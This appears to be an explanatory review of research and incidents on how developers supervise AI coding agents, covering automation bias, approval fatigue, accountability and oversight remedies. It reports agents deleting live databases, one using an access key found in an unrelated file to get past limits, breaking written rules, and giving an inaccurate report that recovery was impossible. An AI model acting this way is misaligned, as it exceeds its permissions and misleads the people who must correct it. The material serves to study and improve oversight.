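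Welter and colleagues found that developers tended to accept Copilot's suggestions with less scrutiny than a human partner's. Sven Apel, who led the research group, attributes this to a degree of complacency. The format may also explain some of the difference, because the version of Copilot in the study mainly offered code, so there was less point in asking it questions aloud than in asking a human partner. The study had only 13 sessions, so a few unusually talkative or trusting people could also have affected the result.

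Copilot sometimes made developers more careful by reminding them of details they might have overlooked, such as saving their changes to the database.

For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) observed seven students and seven professionals doing more natural work. Each participant spent an hour on their own project while thinking aloud, and could use any language model they liked. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions and judged whether each reflected a cognitive bias, a way of thinking that leads people away from sound reasoning.

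They found bias in 456 of the 808 actions that involved a language model (56.4%). Their totals imply a rate of 43.7% for the other actions. The abstract wrongly gives 56.4% as the share of all biased actions that involved a language model, which was 46.4%. The most common category was a preference for quick results over lasting ones, found in 19.3% of actions involving a model. "Suggester preference", the category that includes automation bias, came second at 12.6%.

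These percentages depend on a broad definition of bias. One category covered treating the model as a person, such as by thanking it. The researchers also judged bias by how people seemed to be thinking, not by whether their decisions turned out badly. Developers later undid or abandoned 29.8% of the biased actions involving a model, compared with 29.5% of all actions involving a model. The bias label is therefore of little use for predicting which actions developers would undo or abandon within the hour, and an hour is too short to reveal most silent defects.

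The sessions show how people can test code without understanding it. One developer asked ChatGPT for a data dashboard, pasted in the answer without reading it, and got an error. He switched to another assistant and kept pasting in its answers until one ran, seven minutes later. This may be sensible for a throwaway page, but it would have been useless for the customer-record merge, because the faulty code ran without errors.

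### Decisions with more than one good answer

Developers and analysts also have to make choices that no test can settle. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data whether one thing caused another). Each specialist analysed data with a coding agent and recommended a policy. At four points in the analysis, two options were defensible, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The agent made the best honest case it could for that option, and the participants did not know about the coin flip.

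They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have chosen it half the time by chance, so a rough interpretation is that the agent determined 72% of these decisions and had no effect on the other 28%, half of which matched its option by chance.

Neither option was wrong, so this is not automation bias in the usual sense. When two methods are equally good, following a well-argued suggestion may be reasonable. But other people would find it hard to tell where the decision came from. When participants justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. If a company's analysts all use the same agent, a second analyst's agreement may be weaker confirmation than it appears.

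### Approving what an agent does

Supervising an agent includes checking its actions as well as its code. An agent may run commands, read files, install software or contact other computers, and these actions can do damage that doesn't appear in the finished code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents whose user approves individual commands from more autonomous ones whose user sees only the result. A mistake by a more autonomous agent can reach shared systems before anyone has checked it.

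Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate was 97% by August.

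A high approval rate doesn't prove that developers are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive developer should approve about 97% of all requests. To measure attention, researchers need to know how developers respond to the dangerous ones.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

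The testers were not working on their own projects and may have guessed that nothing bad could happen, so the experiment probably overstates how readily developers would approve the same command at work. The decline during the session is hard to interpret, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner and the later group may have contained more of them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to support replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check. But even the 17% early in a session is very low, and fatigue cannot explain most of it.

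Permission requests are like alarms that are nearly always false. They appear whether the agent wants to list the files in a folder or delete them, so developers can infer almost nothing about danger from seeing one. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

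The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They can evidently disagree with an agent when asked about what they want it to do. They may also reject plans more often than routine commands because plans are easier to find fault with, and because rejecting one is a normal way to ask for changes.

### Careful reviewers and careless approvals

Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without checking them closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, and the difference was not statistically significant.

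The survey's total is high because it counts anyone who was often casual about at least one of seven types of action. The largest share for any single type was 36%, for contacting the internet or other outside services. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, the share was 21%. Approving a familiar command quickly can also be sensible, and Wu and colleagues avoid calling it a mistake.

Developers who inspected "diffs", which show the exact lines that have changed, were more careful about approving four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

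Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical harm also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action.

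Hearing about an accident probably doesn't make people careless. It is more likely that developers who approve a lot see more go wrong, or that people who give agents a lot of freedom also follow news about them more closely. Some respondents may also tick more boxes than others. The answers are self-reports from one survey, so we can't tell from them which came first, and people who call their reviews careful may be wrong.

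The survey also suggests why developers let problems through. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These developers may know they are taking a risk, unlike the confident participants in Dissanayake's experiment.

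### What experienced users do differently

Experienced Claude Code users approved every action automatically in a larger share of sessions than new users did, yet they also interrupted the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which draws on Anthropic's data, reports full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions for new users and over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's own account, puts interruptions at 5% of turns for users with around ten sessions and around 9% for more experienced ones.

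Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when needed. People supervise competent colleagues this way, and it may be a better use of developers' attention than approving hundreds of steps. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers likewise said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary.

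These numbers could also reflect growing complacency. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing one, but once they switch on automatic approval, they can only interrupt it. Interruptions should therefore become more common even if users watch less closely than before. And an increase from 5% to 9% of turns is small compared with the number of individual checks that automatic approval removes.

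Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers interrupted the agent because it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Many interruptions therefore probably keep the work on course without doing much for safety. Interrupting also depends on developers noticing that something looks wrong, and they may never notice a silent defect.

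Neither interpretation accounts for people who stopped using the agent. Those who found it unreliable may have quit long before their 750th session, leaving a group with good reason to trust it. Automatic approval was also off by default, so its use may have risen partly because people discovered the setting. To choose between the interpretations, researchers would need to know how often each group stopped a harmful action and how often each let one through.

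### Does the software get worse?

The best-known early evidence that AI assistants make code less safe comes from an experiment by Perry and colleagues with a much older generation of tools. As Wu and colleagues summarise it, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Models now write far better code, so the finding about security may no longer hold. The finding about confidence has lasted better, since Dissanayake's participants were also sure of programs that were wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Samuel Kaufman and others, whose title calls programmers "poor and overconfident judges" of assertions written by language models. (An assertion is a line of code that checks whether something is true.)

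Jha and colleagues cite a more recent audit of 200 finished applications that people had built largely by telling an AI what they wanted (vibe coding). More than 90% had at least one security weakness. Publishing such an application without reading its code is therefore risky, but the figure alone doesn't show that AI made the software less secure, because software written by hand also has weaknesses. Many of the builders may also have known too little about programming to review the code at all.

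Some evidence, however, suggests that developers who use AI may take fewer wrong turns. In the sessions that Zhou and colleagues observed, developers later undid or abandoned 25% of their actions, compared with about 53% in an earlier study of programming without language models. But the two studies observed different developers on different projects, and in Zhou and colleagues' sessions, developers undid actions that involved a language model more often than other actions.

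A company could also count how many finished changes its developers later revert, or undo, but this would miss many silent defects. A team reverts a change only if someone notices the problem, traces it to that change, and decides to undo it rather than correct it. Even after the woman's phone call, the mail-order company might have corrected the matching rule in a new change, and the original would not have been counted as a revert.

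The share of changes that are reverted can stay steady while defects rise, if people notice a smaller share of the defects. Suppose that 5% of changes used to contain a serious defect and that the team found and reverted two-fifths of those, or 2% of all changes. If 8% of changes now contained one and the team found and reverted only a quarter of those, it would still revert 2% of all changes. These numbers are invented, and the share with defects could just as well have fallen. To find out, someone would have to examine random samples of old and new changes equally closely.

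The share of bad changes also doesn't measure their total number. If output doubles and the share stays the same, customers get twice as many bad changes, though also twice as many good ones.

### What carries over from the cockpit

The older experiments explain some of these results better than others. Parasuraman's participants missed automation failures mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, but Dissanayake's participants had no competing task and still left 61% of the silent defects in place. Noticing a stray pointer on a gauge takes little more than looking at it, whereas finding the refund defect took some thought about what could go wrong. Skill therefore probably matters more in reviewing code than in watching gauges, and removing distractions may help developers less than it would help pilots.

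The closest thing developers have to the reliable gauges in Skitka's experiment is a set of tests, but tests show only that the code works in the cases someone thought of. Wu and colleagues cite interviews in which developers sometimes treated passing tests as evidence that unfamiliar code was correct. Tests are thus another automated system that developers can rely on too much, particularly if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests.

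The lack of feedback carries over well to software and may be worse there. A missed alarm in a simulator ends within seconds, but a defect can go unnoticed in a program for months. By the time it does damage, the developer may have approved hundreds of other changes without learning anything from the mistake.

In other respects, developers are better off than pilots. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine may have only moments to recover, but a developer can usually leave a change until the next morning, try it on a copy of the data, release it to a few users first and restore the previous version if it fails. These precautions reduce the harm from a bad approval, so a light check that would be reckless in a cockpit may be reasonable for a change to the colour of a button.

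Some of an agent's actions, like a pilot's, are hard or impossible to undo. Nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it to a public website, and deleted files may have no backup. The developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed seem to recognise this. When asked what would make them give agents more freedom, 34 of the 175 whose answers the researchers coded wanted ways to limit or undo the damage from mistakes.

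Even restoring old code doesn't necessarily undo what the new code did. The mail-order company could put back the previous version of its program within minutes of the woman's phone call, but several hundred pairs of customers would still have their orders and addresses mixed together. The company couldn't simply restore an old copy of the database, because that would erase four days of genuine new orders.

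## Who answers for a mistake made by a coding agent?

Companies and software projects generally expect people to answer for a coding agent's mistakes, but they disagree about which people. Replit's chief executive apologised after an agent the company sold deleted a customer's database in 2025. Amazon blamed user error when press reports linked another agent to an outage there. Calling the agent a tool doesn't settle who is responsible, because a tool has a maker as well as a user.

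### A deleted database

Replit lets people build applications by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying it out, wrote on X that the agent had deleted his live application's database during a "code freeze", when nothing was supposed to change.

The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Lemkin's complaint: "I understand Replit is a tool, with flaws like every tool." He then asked how anyone could use it for live work if it ignored orders and deleted data. He accepted that ordinary flaws do not count against a tool, but thought these did.

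Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. According to Fortune (2025), he announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, better ways to restore lost work, and a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund. Masad treated the deletion as the toolmaker's problem rather than blaming Lemkin for trusting an experiment with live data.

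In messages quoted by Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and that it had violated explicit instructions. Taken literally, these messages would excuse both Lemkin and Replit, because the blame would fall on the agent.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as The Stack points out, Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The Stack also notes that "production" overstates what was a quickly built test project.

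### An outage at Amazon

The second incident happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, in a report summarised by GeekWire, that engineers had let Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes and sells, change a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

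Amazon replied that the disruption was brief and affected only a service for tracking cloud spending in one of its 39 regions. It blamed a misconfigured role, meaning someone had set the access permissions wrongly, and argued that the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon's statement includes no messages from Kiro, so it gives no explanation from Kiro to compare with the Replit agent's.

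| Explanation | Who gave it | Closest meaning of "just a tool" |
|---|---|---|
| All tools have flaws, but this one is unusable if it ignores orders | Lemkin | Rejects the claim that the error does not count against the tool |
| The deletion should never have been possible | Replit's chief executive | None of the three, since he accepted the maker's responsibility |
| The agent "panicked" | Replit's agent | The user is excused |
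| The cause was user error | Amazon | The user is at fault |
| Any tool could have caused it | Amazon | The error does not count against the tool |

Amazon both made and used Kiro, so calling the outage a user error kept the blame inside the company but away from a product it sells. "User" could mean the engineers who let Kiro run or whoever gave it too much access, and Amazon's statement does not specify which. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that Kiro reportedly had an operator's permissions and that no rule required a second person to review its changes. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. If it should have required that review before, some of the fault lies with managers.

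Gizmodo objects that although a person could have made the same error, an AI agent made it. The outage may have required both the permissions and the agent's choice. Suppose, using invented rates, that engineers with this level of access would wrongly delete a live system once in 10,000 tasks, and an agent once in 500. An engineer could then have caused the outage too, as Amazon argues, but using the agent would still have made it 20 times as likely. We can't work out the real rates from a single outage or from the fact that people also make mistakes.

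Amazon gave the same explanation three weeks later for a problem on its shopping site. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates the statement to 11 March. Amazon said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It still described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and as a user error that its systems had allowed to spread. If the engineer could have found the correct information, following the advice was a commission error. The engineer may well have been careless, but the wrong advice was still part of the cause.

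### Who signs, and what they must disclose

Under the current Linux kernel documentation, as before, only a human can sign off a contribution, and that person takes full responsibility for it from the start. The rule on disclosing AI use has changed repeatedly.

The Linux kernel documentation for Linux 7.0 told contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI agent and its model version. In July 2026 the kernel developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the tag. He argued that not everyone followed the rule, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that it was unclear why the project wanted the information. A later version of the documentation replaced these details with the general label "LLM", for large language model. Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept, agreed to remove the tag altogether at a meeting in Prague on 8 October, according to Slashdot's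 *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026).

Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) explains why the tag was not working. Only about 10% of the 18,533 changes made for Linux 7.3 had it, although kernel developers believed that far more had involved AI. If the true share had been 40% and every tag accurate, a third of the untagged changes would have involved AI. Reviewers would then have learned very little from a missing tag, though a tag that was present would still have been informative.

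Slashdot's headline goes too far, because contributors are still supposed to disclose their use of AI. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tell them to be open about where content came from, understand everything they submit, and be ready to answer reviewers' comments. Laurent Pinchart (2026), a kernel developer, had pointed out in reply to Layton that this separate request would still apply without the tag. One maintainer wrote in the same discussion that the information helped in deciding how to review a change and how urgently.

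After the October meeting, maintainers wanted contributors to put the information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes to reviewers, instead of the permanent changelog. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that when serious defects turn up later, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced them. That is a real loss, though the old tags would have been a poor basis for studying this, because people who bothered to add them may also have checked their code more carefully than people who did not.

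Linus Torvalds defends the kernel's approach by comparing AI with other tools. Linuxiac reports that he sarcastically suggested banning compilers to make developers prove they understood their programs by writing low-level code by hand. The comparison has limits, because an agent doesn't just translate what a programmer has written, as a compiler does, but also fills in what the programmer left unspecified. Still, his demand that contributors understand what they are doing does not depend on the comparison.

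Meeting that demand doesn't guarantee correct code, as one of Torvalds's own contributions shows. In October he submitted changes to make it faster for many processors to read files at once. Slashdot, citing The New Stack, reports that Claude Code wrote the code, the tests and the first documentation, and reviewed the code under his direction. Although few people know the kernel better than Torvalds, other reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. Making a person responsible settles who must respond when a fault is found, but other people may still have to find it.

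Unlike a contributor's sign-off on code, Amazon's peer-review rule covers access to live systems. It can therefore catch an action such as deleting an environment, which may not appear in the signed code. It also involves a second person before any damage is done, although Skitka's two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone. In its March statement, Amazon denied having introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

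There is little direct evidence on whether signing for AI-written code makes people review it better. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who said they would accept less autonomy from AI on tasks where they were responsible for the outcome. Responsibility may therefore affect how much people delegate in the first place. But the survey only asked developers what they would accept, and in practice they may be less cautious when a deadline is close.

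Responsibility becomes less clear when AI reviews the code. In *Citation Needed* (2026), a talk proposal for a kernel developers' conference, Fuad Tabba describes Sashiko, a program that reviews changes on many of the kernel's mailing lists. It finds real bugs but also reports false ones, such as a fault based on a hardware detail that does not exist. A maintainer who neither wrote the report nor chose to submit it must then spend time disproving it. Tabba argues that a plausible but false report is worse than a missed bug, which is surely true of some bugs but not others.

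When a contributor finds a bug with an AI assistant, the kernel's rules require the assistant to try to produce a reproducer, a test that makes the bug appear, and to leave the result for a human to review. The assistant must never send anything itself.

### Tool or agent?

Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that people should call AI a tool and keep it under human control. For Margaryan, an agent acts with forethought and intention, and regulates and reflects on its own behaviour, which machines currently cannot do. The philosopher Jan Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that the more people humanise AI systems, the more easily the companies that build them can avoid responsibility.

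Margaryan is arguing against the historian Yuval Harari, who said on television that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent" because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. They disagree partly about what "agent" means. Software engineers call a program an agent if it chooses its own steps, whether or not it has intentions, so Kiro could be an agent in that sense and still fail all of Margaryan's tests.

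Makers of AI can also avoid responsibility by calling it a tool. Amazon argued that any developer tool could have caused the outage, which moved the blame away from its own product. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe a similar defence in health insurance. Families are suing UnitedHealth over an algorithm that they say wrongly denied care to patients. UnitedHealth answers that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. This may be true, but it directs attention to the reviewers and away from the people who chose the algorithm.

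Killoran and Park agree with Wasserziehr that AI cannot be responsible, because it lacks moral understanding and cannot make amends. But they think investigators can learn from people who blame it. Complaints that nobody understands the system suggest its makers explained it badly. Complaints that it overruled people suggest someone gave it too much authority, and moral outrage suggests it broke a shared norm.

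Lemkin's complaint that the agent ignored all orders fits the second kind, and Replit's planning-only mode addressed it directly. But separating the databases was probably the more important fix, since it would protect live data even from an agent that misunderstood its orders. Nothing in the complaint suggested that fix. People blame what they can see, so an investigation can start with their complaints but should also look for causes they didn't notice.

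A third incident shows the practical difference between the two views more clearly. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details. It searched for an access key, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.

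Railway's system had treated the agent like any other program with a valid key. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that this had suited the scripts developers use to run routine jobs. A script carries out the steps someone wrote, whereas an agent works from its interpretation of the task, which can drift. Railway recovered the data and now delays such deletions by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made through its website.

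Someone who thinks of an agent as one more tool may give it the same access as a script, while someone impressed by its ability to choose its own steps may restrict it. Neither view requires that decision, since people consider a chainsaw a tool and still insist on a guard. The views differ more over disclosure. Reviewers have no reason to ask whether a contributor used an agent if it is like a text editor, but they do if it makes choices that the contributor may not have noticed.

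Neither view identifies who should pay. Crane blames Cursor for failing to enforce its safety rules and Railway for issuing an unrestricted key without a warning. Abdelwahab replies that more restricted keys existed, but concedes that Railway had not made it obvious which to choose. PocketOS had stored the key where the agent could find it, though Crane says the company would not have done so if it had known what the key could do. Killoran and Park point out that the law can already divide responsibility in such cases, through product liability for makers, negligence for the organisations that deploy a system, and contributory negligence for users.

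### When the agent explains itself

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent's reply, which he published as a written confession, listed the rules it had broken. Futurism warns that Crane's account is not wholly reliable because it depends heavily on this self-diagnosis.

When someone asks a language model for an explanation, it writes a reply that suits the conversation. If an angry user asks why a database is gone, an admission of guilt suits the conversation. The admission may be accurate, but investigators would have to check it against other records, and they could check only some of it.

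| Statement in an agent's message | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked for the deletion (PocketOS) | The record of the user's instructions |
| It had not read Railway's documentation (PocketOS) | A log of the files and web pages it opened |
| It had guessed that the deletion would affect only test data (PocketOS) | Any reasoning it wrote down beforehand, though this may be incomplete |
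| It had "panicked" (Replit) | Probably nothing |
| Restoring the database would not work (Replit) | Trying it |

The last statement mattered most because it affected what Lemkin did next. According to Fortune, the agent told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work, but he recovered the data. The Stack notes that, according to Replit's introductory guide, rollbacks included database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data he could have saved, and the wrong report would have done more lasting harm than the deletion.

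The kernel's developers have written rules for such reports. When an AI assistant proposes a bug fix it could not build or test, or reports a bug it could not reproduce, it must say so explicitly. The documentation explains that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. These rules fit awkwardly with the idea that AI is a tool like any other, because they instruct the assistant to be candid, and developers don't give such instructions to other tools, such as compilers.

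Written rules may not be enough to restrain a coding agent. Cursor's agent broke a rule against destructive commands, then quoted the rule in the same message that described the violation. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice to a model, and that the systems the model connects to must enforce the limits.

An agent can also follow the kernel's rule exactly and still leave out important information. The summary of the customer-record merge was true, and the agent had no failed test or unbuilt code to disclose. A more useful summary would have added that the change assumed each e-mail address belonged to one person. The developer could then have checked this against the warning in the database's documentation, without having to find the assumption in the code.

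## Which forms of oversight does the evidence support?

The best-supported remedies either make a fault visible while it is still easy to fix, or get people to form their own view before they see the system's answer. Warnings, general explanations and extra requests for approval help less. Researchers have tested most of these remedies outside programming, so any estimate of how well they would work for developers who supervise coding agents is partly a guess.

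### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Cognitive forcing means arranging a task so that people have to think before they can accept a machine's answer. They might have to give their own answer first, wait for the machine's, or say what could be wrong with it. People notice when the machine's answer differs from one they have already committed to, but if they see the machine's answer first, they may never work out their own to compare.

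*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared forcing designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. Forcing significantly reduced over-reliance on the AI but did not eliminate it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. If a company lets its developers vote on a review tool, they may therefore reject the most effective one. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others, though some of them might have checked the AI's answers anyway.

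The evidence from coding is more limited. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) reports that software engineers who had used a coding agent mostly discussed the "happy path", the case in which everything goes as planned. It recommends forcing designs but does not test them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) comes closer to how agents work because its participants judged an AI's plans, but it used writing tasks rather than coding tasks.

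Strict forcing would also defeat the purpose of a coding agent, since the developer would have to write the code themselves to have an answer to compare with the agent's. A quicker version is for the developer to spend two minutes, before opening the change, writing down what it must not do and which cases are awkward. This addresses the main weakness Dissanayake and colleagues observed in their experiment, where many participants made only general checks and never tested a risk specific to the task.

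Asking for this on every change would soon become a routine that people follow without thinking. Jarmak describes a study in which twenty programmers checked an AI's suggestions only lightly when they already knew what they wanted, but compared and revised them more when still exploring. Forcing should help more when programmers already know what they want, although those in the study were judging single suggestions rather than an agent's finished work.

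### Explanations and displayed confidence

Explanations help mainly when they make checking easier, and can otherwise do harm. Jarmak summarises five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance if they lowered the effort of checking. People in these experiments also engaged more when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that explanations can increase reliance whether or not the AI is right.

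In the customer-record case, a link to the merged pairs with different first names would have given the developer something to check, whereas a claim that the change "merges duplicates safely by matching on a unique identifier" would only have given them a reason to agree. Jarmak suggests asking what an explanation lets the reviewer check that was previously impossible or too laborious to check.

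Explanations that help people find errors may also make them overconfident. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, cite a study in which a new display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but also raised their false confidence.

Showing the model's uncertainty is meant to direct attention to the parts most likely to be wrong. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* reports that cues flagging likely errors can do this, but it also cites a study in which highlighting code by the probability the model assigned to it did not change programmers' behaviour. That probability measures how expected the text is, not whether the code suits the company's data. Comparing two e-mail addresses is ordinary code, so a model could assign the faulty line a high probability.

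A confidence percentage for the whole change can also be accurate on average without helping the developer decide which changes to read closely. For example, an agent that is right 98% of the time could show "98% confident" on every change.

### Turning silent defects into visible ones

People respond to visible failures, so one remedy is to make more faults visible. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they did not look at much of what an agent was doing "unless it is not working". Another had become more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

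Tests are the usual way to expose a fault, but Jarmak warns that tests written by a model can repeat the mistaken assumptions in its code. A developer can partly avoid this by stating a rule, such as "two people with different names and birth dates never become one record", and having a program search real or generated data for a case that breaks it.

A preview shows what an action will do before it happens. Hossain and colleagues tested previews with 80 volunteers, who each used one of four approval screens to approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent doing office work. Six of the requests broke the user's instructions, sometimes in ways that a single step did not reveal. In one scenario, the user had asked the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent asked to send a file called "report.csv", which looked harmless but contained raw invoice rows.

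| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

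Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging that information may have reduced harmful approvals further, but after statistical adjustment the estimated effect ranged from a drop of about 20 points to a rise of about 4. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests.

Half the requests in this trial were harmful, so the extra time prevented more harm than it would where harmful requests are rare. Suppose that only one request in 1,000 is harmful and that people behave as they did in the trial. Replacing the first screen with the last would add about 17 seconds to each decision, or 4.7 hours per 1,000 requests, and prevent 0.31 harmful approvals. People would therefore spend about 15 more hours reviewing requests for each harmful action stopped, and they would also refuse nearly 60 more harmless requests per 1,000. A good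 preview is therefore justified for a change to the customer database, but not for every command.

### Fewer and better-chosen approval requests

Most approval requests give people little information about what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the designs in use and finds that most show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that people may not be able to tell what even a simple command will do, since approving "python3 setup.py" permits whatever that script contains. It analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative.

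Asking people to approve fewer actions saves time, but it may not make them more careful with the rest. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action themselves. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and left the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, for participants to decide. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

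| Who decided | Requests per person | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| A model, then the person | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

With the model's screening, 70% of the approval requests were for actions people hadn't asked for, compared with 39% when people saw everything. Yet people approved slightly more of those actions with screening (46%) than without it (40%). Eighteen requests may be too few to cause the fatigue that Anthropic found in its testers after 50 or more, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from screening over a working day.

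Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so their rules rarely decided in advance what the assistant could do. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They may have wanted some of these actions, since nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to ring the airport. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

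Narrower permissions may work better. Of the 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to stop the requests. The researchers gave them a version that allowed actions only within a set boundary, instead of everything the tool could do. A click then permitted less, even if the person hadn't read the request.

Time saved on routine requests is useful only if people spend it where a mistake would be serious. Jarmak describes an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which sending selected cases to a person detected about 15% more misbehaviour than having people oversee everything, at a 1% false alarm rate. The researchers were looking for agents that misbehaved covertly, so the figure may not apply to honest mistakes in code.

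A sensible ranking would depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that each request show whether the action can be undone. Deleting a file that has a backup and deleting the only copy are the same type of action, but only the second needs much thought.

In the same study, Hossain and colleagues warn that agents look for another route after a refusal, so a refusal needs a technical limit to back it up. PocketOS discovered this when an agent found a key in an unrelated file. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks where the contents of each file came from. When it could block actions automatically, it cut one agent's rate of harmful outcomes from 43.3% to 5.0%. That test had no human reviewers, so it can't be compared directly with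 the approval screens, but it suggests that software should enforce the rules it can check.

### Planted errors, workload limits and incident records

The support for these three measures is mostly indirect. Planting errors is an established practice in airport security, where X-ray machines add fake weapons to images of real bags. Real weapons are so rare that screeners would otherwise get little practice and almost no feedback. The same reasoning applies to developers whose agent is nearly always right. The closest evidence is that a single early failure made the students in Manzey's study more careful for the rest of a session, and that participants in Dissanayake's study fixed more silent defects after learning what they had missed.

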